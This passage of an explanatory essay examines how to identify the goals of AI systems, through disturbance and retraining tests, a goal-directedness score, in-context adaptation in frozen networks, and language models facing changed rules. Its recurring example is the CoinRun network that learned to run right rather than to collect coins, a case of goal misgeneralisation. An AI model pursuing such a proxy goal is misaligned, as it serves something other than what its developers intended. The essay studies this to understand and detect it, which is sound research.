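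The memorised sequence gives the same result as the rock when it is disturbed, and the same result as the thermostat when its creation process is changed. The two kinds of experiment point to different goals only for the CoinRun network. The human entry describes people in general, so a particular habit or reflex could belong in a different row.

### Why include the creation process?

We would lose the distinction between the rock, which reduces the flow of water by luck, and the Brute, which kept its memorised sequence because the sequence scored well, if we took the simpler approach of judging each system by what it does now. Kenton and colleagues argue that adaptation separates the effects a system aims at from those it merely happens to have. For example, the CoinRun network's running also makes the scenery scroll past, but training would still have produced a network that ran to the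 right if the scenery had scrolled differently.

In *Functions*, the philosopher Larry Wright (1973) proposed a similar way to identify what a thing is for. Its function is *Z* if it is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* results from its being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. On this account, the function of the network's running is to get coins, because training kept that policy for the coins it earned. Getting coins remains the function even on a level where the network runs past the coin, just as pumping remains the function of a failing heart.

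That is useful for saying that the network has gone wrong, since only something with a function can malfunction. But it doesn't help predict where the network will go. An evaluator who knew only the function would wrongly expect the network to turn back for the coin.

Christopher Boorse (1976) objected to Wright with the example of a hose that leaks a gas that knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, but that isn't its purpose. The causal definition has a similar problem, because someone would have mended the hose if the gas had been harmless. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only decisions adapt in this way, which doesn't help someone trying to find out whether a system makes decisions.

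In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause, and the distinction fits the two tests well. A triggering cause sets off behaviour at a particular moment, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect rather than another. When a thermostat turns on the heater, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature, and the structuring cause is whatever led the engineer to wire the thermostat so that cold turns the heater on. In CoinRun, an approaching enemy triggers a jump, and training explains why enemies lead to jumps. We study triggering causes when we disturb a running system and structuring causes when we retrain it.

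Dretske treated natural selection and learning as different kinds of structuring cause. He held that natural selection explains why there are moths with a certain kind of wiring, but not why an individual moth has it, whereas learning changes the individual. On this view, a trained network is more like an animal that has learned something than like a moth with an inborn reflex, because training changed that network's own weights. But that similarity doesn't settle whether the network learned to get coins or to go right, since the two coincided throughout its training.

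Everitt instead distinguished systems that inherit their agency from whatever made them, such as the thermostat and the spinal reflex, from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans qualify as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably doesn't. Everitt described these ideas as half-developed, but they are useful for interpreting the table. By this distinction, the thermostat, the memorised sequence and the CoinRun network have at most inherited agency.

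The word "inherited" can mislead, though, because a system may not inherit its maker's goal. Langosco and colleagues give the example of evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love. Similarly, evolution presumably kept the reflex that pulls a hand from a flame because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But the reflex responds to heat, and works the same way in someone who will never have children.

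### From scratch, or from where training stopped?

"Retraining" can mean two different experiments. In one, the experimenter trains a network from scratch with new random weights. The original network plays no part, so the result shows what the training process produces in a changed world. Because two runs of the same training can differ by chance, the experimenter needs to compare several networks trained on the old game with several trained on the new one.

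Further training starts from the original network's weights, so what the network has already learned can affect the outcome, as Brown and Young (2026) show in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained 12 networks in small mazes, each to find a different kind of object, such as a red cross. The objects came in three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each network further, each copy on a different red or black object, which produced another 96 networks. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

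Next, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the network reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, many of which included colours or shapes that the networks had never seen. Each network's choices were fairly consistent. When they scored every object based on some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs, excluding near-ties.

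The first stage of training clearly affected what the networks preferred after retraining. For example, a network that learned to find a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with a network that had only learned to find the cross.

Early training also affected what a network learned later. If the second object had the same colour as the first, the network came to value that colour more and learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises both until the sum reaches a target, and if the object is already worth something, less remains to learn. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn:

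| Value of | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on red crosses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained only on red diamonds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on red diamonds, then on red crosses | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

At the start of its second stage, the network in the last row already gives a red cross a value of 1 because of its colour. The required value is 2, and training then splits the missing 1 equally between red and cross. This brings the red cross to 2 but raises a red diamond to 2.5, so in this simplified case the network would prefer its old target to the one it had just learned to find. The actual outcome varies with the objects because some features are easier to learn than others. Brown and Young found that crosses had by far the strongest effect.

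They also compared different versions of the model on a larger set of 298 networks. The full model correctly predicted which of two objects a network preferred in 88% of cases, against 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both stages but not their order reached 87%, so the order mattered only slightly overall. All of these results come from one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each combination.

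Suppose we took the CoinRun network that runs right and trained it further with the coins in random places. It might learn to collect them but still drift right on levels without a coin. The experiment would show how readily this network changes and what it keeps, but it would not directly test the frozen network's goal, because further training produces a new policy. A quick recovery is also hard to interpret. Brown and Young's networks often scored badly when their target changed and then recovered rapidly, but some never scored badly at all, because the new target shared a feature they already pursued.

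Further training is most relevant when a network will keep learning in use. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes an algorithm called ACE that kept learning on the test levels without any reward information. The resulting network went back for the coin in a situation where the standard network stayed stuck. In this case, the system to evaluate includes both the network and the algorithm that is still changing it. If the weights will stay frozen in use, further training shows only what the network could become.

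### Scoring a frozen policy

It is also possible to ask how well a goal explains a policy without training anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. For a single decision between *n* actions, it comes to:

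score = average of log(*P*) − log(1/*n*)

*P* is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the system actually took. For a series of decisions, the scores add up.

To predict a system's actions from a goal, we need to know how competent the system is. For every level of competence, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that achieves the goal exactly that well and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actions.

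In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to going toward the cheese and 0.2 to going away:

0.8 × log(0.8) + 0.2 × log(0.2) = −0.50

Random guessing gives log(0.5), or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that chose at random would score 0. One that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the location of the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

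We can apply this measure to a simplified CoinRun in which the character starts in the middle of a level and goes left or right. Suppose the network always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, the network scores 0.69 both for the goal of reaching the coin and for the goal of reaching the right-hand end. If we move the coin to the left in half the levels, the score for the coin drops to 0 and the score for the right-hand end stays at 0.69. This is the same result we get from watching the frozen network, and with either method we need levels in which the coin and the right-hand end are in different places to distinguish the two goals.

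A policy scores highly only if the task is hard enough for success to be informative. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area and measured policies that reached it perfectly. The score for reaching the target fell as the area grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. When the algorithm instead searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal explained their behavior better than the one they had been given.

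The measure also depends on which variables the goal may involve. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would not be very insightful. A low score may only mean that the variables tested did not include the one the system's goal involves. Calculating the score requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment, and it may take too much computation for large systems.

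MacDermott and colleagues present the measure as an improvement on the causal definition because it comes in degrees, they have run it on small examples, and nobody has to decide which variables are mechanisms. In the mouse example, the procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only when the model includes mechanisms, although the mouse behaves the same either way. The new measure gives the same score with or without them.

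*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The objection has some force because the score depends on which variables are chosen. Still, two investigators who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the levels will calculate the same score. If they disagree about those choices, they can debate them openly, which is harder when someone simply declares that a network wants coins.

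The main disadvantage, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them into different situations. They suggest that changing the system's environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that only happen to fit its behaviour, but they leave this to future work. For the CoinRun network, this would mean scoring the same frozen policy on many arrangements of coins, walls and starting points.

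## Can a network with frozen weights adapt to a changed world?

A network with frozen weights can adapt if it has a memory. It always chooses moves by the same rule, but that rule uses the history of the episode as well as the current screen, so the same screen can lead to different moves at different times.

Suppose engineers train a paddle network on many games and secretly reverse the left and right controls in one game out of twenty. The game also jolts the paddle now and then, so the effect of a press matches the true polarity only 90% of the time. When a new game starts, the odds that its controls are reversed are 1 to 19. A contrary effect, such as the paddle going left after a press to the right, is nine times as likely with reversed controls (0.9) as with normal ones (0.1). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each contrary effect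 multiplies the odds by nine:

| Contrary effects so far | Odds of reversal | Probability of reversal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 | Press toward the ball |
| 1 | 9 to 19 | 0.32 | Press toward the ball |
| 2 | 81 to 19 | 0.81 | Press away from the ball |
| 3 | 729 to 19 | 0.97 | Press away from the ball |

An ordinary effect divides the odds by nine, so one contrary effect followed by one ordinary effect brings the probability back to 0.05.

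A network that follows this table switches after the second contrary effect because its memory has changed, although its weights have not. A recurrent network's memory is a set of numbers that it carries from each step to the next. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, rereads a record of the episode so far, called its context. Neither has to calculate probabilities. A single stored number would be enough if it rose by a fixed amount after each contrary effect and fell by the same amount after each ordinary one. The sign in the adaptive controller did a similar job, but an engineer wrote the rule for flipping it.

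### How training produces a learner

Training can find such a rule because no simpler rule scores well in all the games. A network without memory can't tell which kind of game it is in, so the best it can do is play normally and lose the twentieth game.

In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks that could adapt to a task without further changes to their weights. Duan and colleagues called their method RL², and Wang and colleagues used a very similar one. Both gave the network its previous action and reward as inputs, so that it could connect what it had done with what followed. In this approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, a slow algorithm adjusts the weights over many tasks, and the resulting network learns quickly within a single task by changing its memory.

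Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that such training amounts to learning Bayesian updating. A network that does as well as possible over a mixture of tasks has to behave as if it were working through the table above, with starting odds set by how often each kind of task occurred in training.

In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) give the mathematics for a system that acts as well as observes. They imagine a designer who has a suitable policy for each possible world but doesn't know which world the system will face. The system keeps a probability for each world and chooses that world's policy with the same probability. After one contrary effect, it would therefore press away from the ball 32% of the time.

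The system must not treat its own presses as evidence about whether the controls are reversed. A player with reversed controls presses away from the ball, so a system that learned from its own behaviour could press away once by chance and become more confident that the controls were reversed. Ortega and Braun prevent this by treating each action as an intervention, so that the system learns only from the action's observed effect.

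Laskin and colleagues introduced a different method, algorithm distillation, a few years after RL². Researchers record an ordinary learning algorithm as it improves at many tasks, then train a transformer to continue such records. The transformer learns to imitate the improvement as well as the final skill. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, applied meta-reinforcement learning to a very large collection of simulated three-dimensional tasks. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) groups these methods as in-context reinforcement learning. Its definition requires that the weights stay fixed and that the system use its experience to improve its later actions, so following an instruction in a prompt is not enough to qualify.

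### The locked chest

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, checked how closely a trained network follows the Bayesian calculation. In their text game, a key opens a chest with a normal lock 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but a hammer does. A failed key looks the same with either lock. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that the lock has changed should be 21% after one failure and 57% after two.

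The researchers trained small transformers, with about 10 million weights each, on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched tools with exactly these probabilities. With their weights frozen, the transformers gave the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two. They switched sooner when 30% of locks had changed.

Further training with rewards made the transformers more decisive. The hammer is the better choice once the probability that the lock has changed exceeds about 44%. The training lowered their chance of choosing the hammer after one failure to 10% and raised it after two failures to 77%. Because only choices earned rewards, the training improved the choices even though the new percentages are worse estimates of the probability that the lock has changed.

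Reward training did not always produce a network that adapts. In another experiment, players in the scripted games seldom switched tools in time. The training algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it can't reinforce a switch that none of the attempts contains. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. Some runs with identical settings had opposite results. A run had an even chance of success when the researchers expected about 35 groups to contain a winning switch.

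This creates a problem for the retraining test. Two of these networks could have the same reward rule and the same set of games, yet only one might respond to a changed lock without further training. To find out which one we have, we need to change the lock and see whether the frozen network responds.

### Reversed controls without retraining

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole. The controls worked normally in some episodes, but in others commands had the opposite effect or two controls were swapped. The networks had to infer which case applied from experience, with no change to their trained weights.

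The researchers scaled the scores so that 1 was about the best possible. In tasks where no single memoryless policy could suit every condition, a memoryless network scored 0.41. A recurrent network called Amago scored 0.73, about the same as a network that was told the condition (0.74), and the researchers' own method scored 0.80. In tasks that varied only quantities such as gravity or friction, the memoryless network scored 0.71, nearly as high as the others. One policy can cope with a change in the strength of an action, as the thermostat did when its heater was weakened, but not with a reversal of the action's effect.

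These scores pool familiar and unfamiliar conditions. On the unfamiliar ones, the researchers' method beat the memoryless network by 58% on average. But only a physical quantity, such as the length of the pole, was new in those conditions. A control is either reversed or not, and the networks had been trained on both cases.

A high score in a changed world doesn't always show that a network is using its memory. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, give the example of a hidden wind that pushes a character across a grid. The character drifts downwind, so its position eventually reveals the wind even to a network with no memory. By their measure, knowing the wind was worth 0.871 for predicting the next step when position gave no clue, but only about 0.08 on the squares the character visited. When they moved the character to a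 random square every second step, the value rose to 0.723. To test whether a frozen network is adapting through memory, an experimenter could clear its memory partway through an episode and see whether the adaptation disappears.

In the experiments by Benad and colleagues, the condition stayed the same throughout each episode. Adapting to a reversal partway through is harder. The table at the start of this section is based on the assumption that the controls never change during a game, so after ten ordinary effects in a row, reversal is so unlikely that the network would need twelve contrary effects to switch. If the training games instead included a 2% chance at every step that the controls would flip, the best rule would give old evidence less weight. After a long run of ordinary effects, one contrary effect would raise the probability of reversal to 0.17 and a second to 0.67. Run and Ding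 call the general problem stale context, meaning evidence that was correct when the network received it but no longer describes its world. They recommend measuring how quickly a system recovers after a change, because a rising average score over a long episode doesn't show that the system can recover.

### Changes unlike those in training

If the controls had never been reversed in training, the starting probability of reversal in the table would be zero, and it would stay zero no matter how many times it was multiplied by nine. A real network isn't an exact Bayesian calculator, so it might still do something useful, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

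Recent experiments suggest that frozen networks can handle new combinations of familiar changes better than a new kind of change. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) studied a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The researchers trained it on worlds with one unusual rule each, then tested it on pairs of rules that had never appeared together in training. It made correct predictions 31.6% of the time with no examples from the new world, and 69.3% of the time with 256 examples in its context. The researchers also tested an unfamiliar kind of rule, a gate that blocks sideways movement. Examples improved the model's overall accuracy but reduced it in cases where the gate should have blocked movement, and the model often predicted movement straight through the gate.

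*Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts how actions will alter a database. In one test, the researchers kept the names of the actions but shuffled their effects. The model's score, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.378 after 16 observed actions to 0.604 after 64. The examples stopped helping when the researchers broke the connection between each action and its result.

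Both systems only predict. When controls are reversed, a system that acts must also choose the right one to press. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report that algorithm distillation, a method for training systems that act, had generalised poorly to unseen tasks. They trained their own system on hundreds of tasks by a different method, and it made clear gains on tasks they had held out. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes an in-context learner that solved unfamiliar decision problems in far fewer episodes than Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns each problem from scratch.

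*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained only on randomly generated decision problems, then frozen and given a small grid with a cliff in the middle. After every 20 steps, the transformer read what had happened and produced a new list of 36 numbers, which determined the policy that chose the next 20 moves. The policy improved, even though the task was quite unlike those in training. The frozen network was acting as a training algorithm for a policy stored in those numbers.

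### Where does a round end?

Whether a frozen network with memory counts as an agent on the causal definition depends on how we divide its experience into rounds. In Kenton and colleagues' example of the mouse on the ice, each round is one play, and the mouse can revise its policy only between rounds. When a network learns only through training, the natural round is a whole episode, because the weights change only afterwards. If the network also has memory, we can choose a different round.

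Suppose the paddle network updates its memory after each ball. If we treat each ball as a round, the network's policy within a round is either "press toward the ball" or "press away from it". When we reverse the controls for the whole game, the network settles on the second policy instead of the first. Its policy depends on what its actions do, so the frozen network adapts and can qualify as an agent by itself.

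If the whole game is treated as one round, the policy is the complete rule for choosing the next press from any history of screens, presses and effects. This rule is the same whether or not the controls are reversed. Only different training would have produced a different rule, so only the policy together with its training process is an agent.

| System | Each ball is a round | The whole game is a round |
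|---|---|---|
| Frozen network without memory | Fixed | Fixed |
| Frozen network with memory | Adapts | Fixed |
| Either network together with its training | Adapts | Adapts |

After a reversal, one frozen network recovers and the other drives the paddle into the wall. We can see this difference only in the shorter rounds, so the choice isn't only about wording, and we have a good reason to use shorter rounds when we want to predict what a finished network will do.

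The shorter rounds can also reveal a different goal. Suppose we run the first of the two checks for a terminal edge by awarding points by coin toss, regardless of where the paddle is. Training would then no longer adapt the network to the controls, so the goal of the network together with its training is the score. But a frozen network that infers the controls from how the paddle moves would still adapt to a reversal, because its rule doesn't depend on the score. The first check therefore points to the paddle's position as the frozen network's goal. The network might fail the second check, which requires it to stop adapting when its presses have no effect, because it could mistake a paddle that drifts left on its own for one with reversed controls.

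Roman Leventov objected that the framework, by using rounds, treats mechanisms as slow to change and therefore fixed within one interaction. Leventov considers this assumption dangerous for reasoning about systems that can reflect on their own policies. A person can change policy after a single event, and other players who know this will take it into account. The causal graph would then need arrows from ordinary variables, such as the latest event, to the policy.

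This objection is serious because Algorithm 1 stops and reports an error if it finds such an arrow. Kenton and colleagues draw these arrows in their bandit derivation, but only until they combine the two plays. We could treat every observation as the start of a new round, but the procedure measures a policy after learning has settled, and a reflective system may never settle. The paddle network shows that sudden changes don't require anything as sophisticated as reflection. If effects matched the true polarity 99% of the time instead of 90%, a single contrary effect would raise the probability of reversal from 0.05 to 0.84, and the network would switch at once.

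For Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency depends on the frame of reference, the lack of a single answer is to be expected. They note that one could draw the boundary of a system around a whole neural network or around just its last few layers. Similarly, if we put the paddle network's memory outside the boundary, what remains is a fixed function that consults some notes. If we put it inside, the system changes as it plays. (The method of Benad and colleagues blurs even the idea of frozen weights, because one network reads the recent past and generates some of the weights of another as the episode goes on.)

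The paper's argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal proof to future work. It quotes the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so we should ask what it is adaptive to. The paddle network adapts to reversed controls, but not to a change in the scoring unless its training included such changes. People can agree on this even if they disagree about where a round ends.

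*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, so each change in the world has a corresponding policy. The map can stay fixed while the policy it outputs changes.

### When the goal moves during the disturbance test

Memory complicates the disturbance test too, because a shove can look like a reversal. Suppose that twice in a row, the paddle network presses right and an experimenter shoves the paddle left. These two contrary effects raise the network's probability of reversal to 0.81, so it presses away from the ball. The experimenter sees the error grow and may conclude that the network wasn't controlling the gap between paddle and ball. If the shoves stop, the next press has its usual effect, the probability falls back to 0.32, and the network returns to normal play.

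The test can also change what the network controls. In a game with two balls, only one of which earns points, a network could learn from the score which ball to follow. If the experimenter's shoves make the network miss a few catches, it may switch to the other ball. The results averaged over the whole test would then suggest that it controlled its distance from neither ball.

The reference value can change while the controlled variable stays the same. If the network learns that a breeze carries the ball 30 pixels to the left as it falls, it may start to hold the paddle 30 pixels to the left of the ball. If an experimenter shoves the paddle 30 pixels to the left just as the reference value changes, the paddle will stay there, as if nothing were controlling its position.

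In a simulator, the experimenter can deal with all three problems by saving the network's memory along with the game state before each set of replays. The result applies only to that memory, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with memories from different histories. Perceptual Control Theory allows reference values to change, since a higher loop can set them for a lower one, as in the program that played Breakout. If a network followed whichever ball earned points, the score might be its higher controlled variable. The experimenter could test this by changing which ball earns points.

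The two views of agency lead to more similar conclusions about a network of this kind, because it resists shoves and recovers from reversed controls without retraining.

### What must a robust network know?

If a network adapts to many different changes, it must have learned something about how its world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. If a system makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. If its decisions are optimal, the model is exact. They studied adaptation without retraining, so the theorem can apply to a frozen network.

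The proof finds the points at which a system changes its mind. Suppose someone decides each day whether to carry an umbrella, and the best policy is to carry it when the chance of rain is above one half. We don't know how often it rains, but we can tell this person that we will make it rain with probability *r* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If it normally rains with probability *p*, then:

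chance of rain = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

If the person starts carrying the umbrella when *r* reaches 0.375, the chance of rain must then be one half, so *p* is 0.2. We have learned how often it rains by watching only the umbrella. Richens and Everitt show that we can recover the causes and probabilities of everything that matters to the decision by asking enough such questions. If the person switched a little late, at 0.4, we would estimate *p* as 0.17, so we can recover only an approximate model from a system that makes small mistakes.

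The theorem has several limits as a way to identify goals. It applies only to systems that are robust to changes in every relevant part of the environment, whereas a paddle network that handles two settings of the controls may contain little more than two policies and a switch. It assumes that we already know the system's goal, and it doesn't cover changes of goal. It also assumes that the system receives information about what has changed, though Richens and Everitt point out that a system that has to detect the change itself needs at least as much knowledge.

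The theorem also leaves out tasks in which actions affect the goal by changing the environment. The person's umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but the network's presses move the paddle, so the original proof doesn't cover reversed controls. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended to such tasks. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to hold "even under mediation", the technical name for this situation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for systems that can pursue many different goals, except those that look only one step ahead, which don't need to learn how their actions change the world.

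Even if a network had a perfect causal model, we could not tell from the model what the network is trying to do. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result, that someone with the right causal model can work out the best policy for any goal in that environment. A network that catches the ball and one that dodges it could use the same model of the paddle, so we would have to watch where each moves to tell them apart.

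## How do language models respond when the rules change during a task?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so its behaviour can change during an episode only because of what it reads. An episode can be as short as one reply. The model rereads its own words as it writes and may correct mistakes, but it gets no feedback from the world during a single reply.

Tool use makes an episode longer. A coding agent, for example, runs a program, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the program again. The harness closes the feedback loop by passing each result back to the model. An episode can last for weeks if the agent saves notes at the end of each session and reads them at the start of the next. Even then, a language model can counter a disturbance only if the harness runs it again and the new text contains some sign of the disturbance.

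### Three experiments on one agent

Suppose we tell an agent to keep a folder of documents backed up, and give it a command that copies one folder onto another. We could try three things:

1. Disturb the task. We delete a backup while the agent is working, leave the copy command alone, and see whether the agent replaces the file.
2. Change what an action does without saying so. We swap the command's source and destination, so that an attempt to update the backup overwrites the documents with their old versions.
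3. Make the same change and describe it in the prompt.

The swap works like a reversed heater, because an agent that keeps using the command as before destroys what it should protect. Disclosing the swap takes one sentence, whereas the paddle network could find out about reversed controls only by playing. Kenton and colleagues point out that natural language makes it easy to tell people that their actions have new consequences, and the same is true of language models. (Whether a model that adapts has a new policy still depends on where a round ends.)

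### Pushing a task off course

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks close to the first experiment, using simulated building blocks. In one task, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then start again or give up. In another, the model had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while the simulator replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones.

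The researchers compared each result with what the model could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing each skill separately. If random choices produce a 15-centimetre tower and a model's skills would allow 18 centimetres, a model that builds 17 centimetres scores two-thirds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on the task with random actions, although neither performed it perfectly.

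Most models did worse when they had to estimate the blocks' heights from noisy measurements. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

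The researchers already knew the goal because they had put it in the prompt, and they did not test rival guesses about what the model was holding steady. Of the three experiments, the only one that nobody appears to have published in full is a disturbance test to discover which variable a language model controls.

If the backup agent replaces a deleted backup, it might be controlling the contents of the backup folder or only the list of file names. To find out which, we could replace a backup with an empty file of the same name. An agent that can read file sizes but leaves the empty file in place is probably not controlling the contents. We would need to repeat the test from the same saved state, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

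*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game that could help to compare disturbances with mechanism changes. Some events in the game move the player to another square, while changes in a hidden "weather" variable make actions more or less reliable. An evaluator would need some runs with only one kind of event, because a lower score in a game with both wouldn't show which kind the model had failed to handle.

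### Payoffs that switch

Reversal learning is a standard way to study responses to unannounced rule changes. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and at some point the better machine becomes the worse one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave this task to Centaur, a language model trained further on records of human psychology experiments. The payoffs switched once, at trial 50. Over 32 runs, Centaur showed only a weak tendency to move away from the machine that had stopped paying, and in some runs it showed none. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals.

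Centaur's training rewarded it for predicting people's choices, which is different from choosing well. The paper illustrates the difference with a simple rule that tends to repeat the previous choice. This rule predicts choices in the reversal task reasonably well, because players mostly stay with the same machine, but it gives a player no reason to switch machines after a reversal.

General-purpose models can also be slow to switch after losses. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 changed machines after at most 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after about 10%, at the settings that made their choices least random. With much more randomness, Gemini's rate rose as high as 51%. Rarely switching is reasonable when the payoffs are fixed, because even a machine that pays out on 80% of plays loses one time in five, and a player who left after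 each loss would earn less. But if the better machine became the worse one, a player who still switched after only 3% of losses would take about 33 losses on average to leave it.

Other experiments found almost the opposite tendency. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), 78% to 91% of models' choices matched a simple rule based on the most recent outcomes. A player who followed such a rule would recover quickly from a reversal but would also chase lucky payouts. Language models can therefore rely too heavily on old evidence or overreact to new evidence, depending on the task, the prompt and the settings.

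In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, perhaps to shape. A player who keeps sorting by colour is making perseverative errors. All the models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) were much less accurate than people, and they did not make perseverative errors less often as they gained experience with the new rule. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported a better result for models that can process images.

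Some perseverative errors are unavoidable, because a player who isn't warned has to get a card wrong to discover that the rule has changed. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT-4o made more perseverative errors than other errors under every wording of the task tested, and counted this as a sign of skill. How soon the errors stop matters more than whether they occur, as with the brief runaway when people use a reversed mouse.

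### Does a score teach the model anything?

A model could adapt to changed payoffs by using its rewards as evidence. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked models to attempt a task repeatedly, and each attempt received a numerical score. Before each new attempt, the model read all its earlier responses and their scores. Its responses improved as this record grew, even when the model scored them itself. The researchers concluded that language models can do reinforcement learning within their context.

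In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use scores as a guide to improve their answers. They reversed, randomised or removed the scores given to six models on four benchmarks. If a model had been using the scores as a guide, reversing them should have led it to worse answers. But the models improved almost exactly as before, even when prompted to reason about rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts also worked as well as unaltered ones.

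Language models may still learn from rewards. Kwon and colleagues found a small effect of the reward in the simplest arrangement, where the model reads raw records of attempts and scores. But a rising score is poor evidence that a model is pursuing the score. To test whether it is, we have to change what earns the reward and see whether the model's behaviour follows.

### A rule that changes halfway through

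*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks whose rules changed mid-episode without notice. The models acted as decision-makers in settings such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Each case contained several numbers, only some of which mattered, and the model had to choose one of four responses, ranging from mild to strong. It could also invent test cases and see how well each response would do. Partway through, one number stopped mattering, another started to matter, and the effect of a third reversed, so a high reading that had called for a strong response might now call for a mild one.

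On a scale where random choices score 0 and the best choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and the small model Llama-3.1-8B 8. Six of the models had learned enough before the rules changed for their scores to have room to fall. Their scores dropped by an average of 27 points immediately after the change, then partly recovered, finishing 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

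The models had particular trouble with reversals. In 17.7% of episodes, they correctly identified which number had dropped out and which had replaced it but missed the reversal. The opposite happened in only 4.1%. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because a model got credit for noticing a reversal only if it knew the direction of the effect both before and after the change. In more than a third of the episodes that the researchers could compare, the model described the rule the same way before and after it changed.

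When Wang and colleagues forced the models to try more test cases, the average score fell by 2 points. Repeating a case from before the change helped more, because a different result on the same case is direct evidence of a new rule. Models that repeated old cases more often in an episode generally identified the change better. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more old cases than Gemini 3.8 Flash and still identified fewer changes, so a model also has to draw the right conclusion from the results.

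The harness caused some of the difficulty. It removed from the model's context the cases the model had already decided, leaving only the scores and the model's own test cases. Keeping the decided cases in context raised the average score by 9.4 points. A model's failure to adapt may therefore result either from an inability to use the evidence or from a harness that removes it.

### When the prompt describes the change

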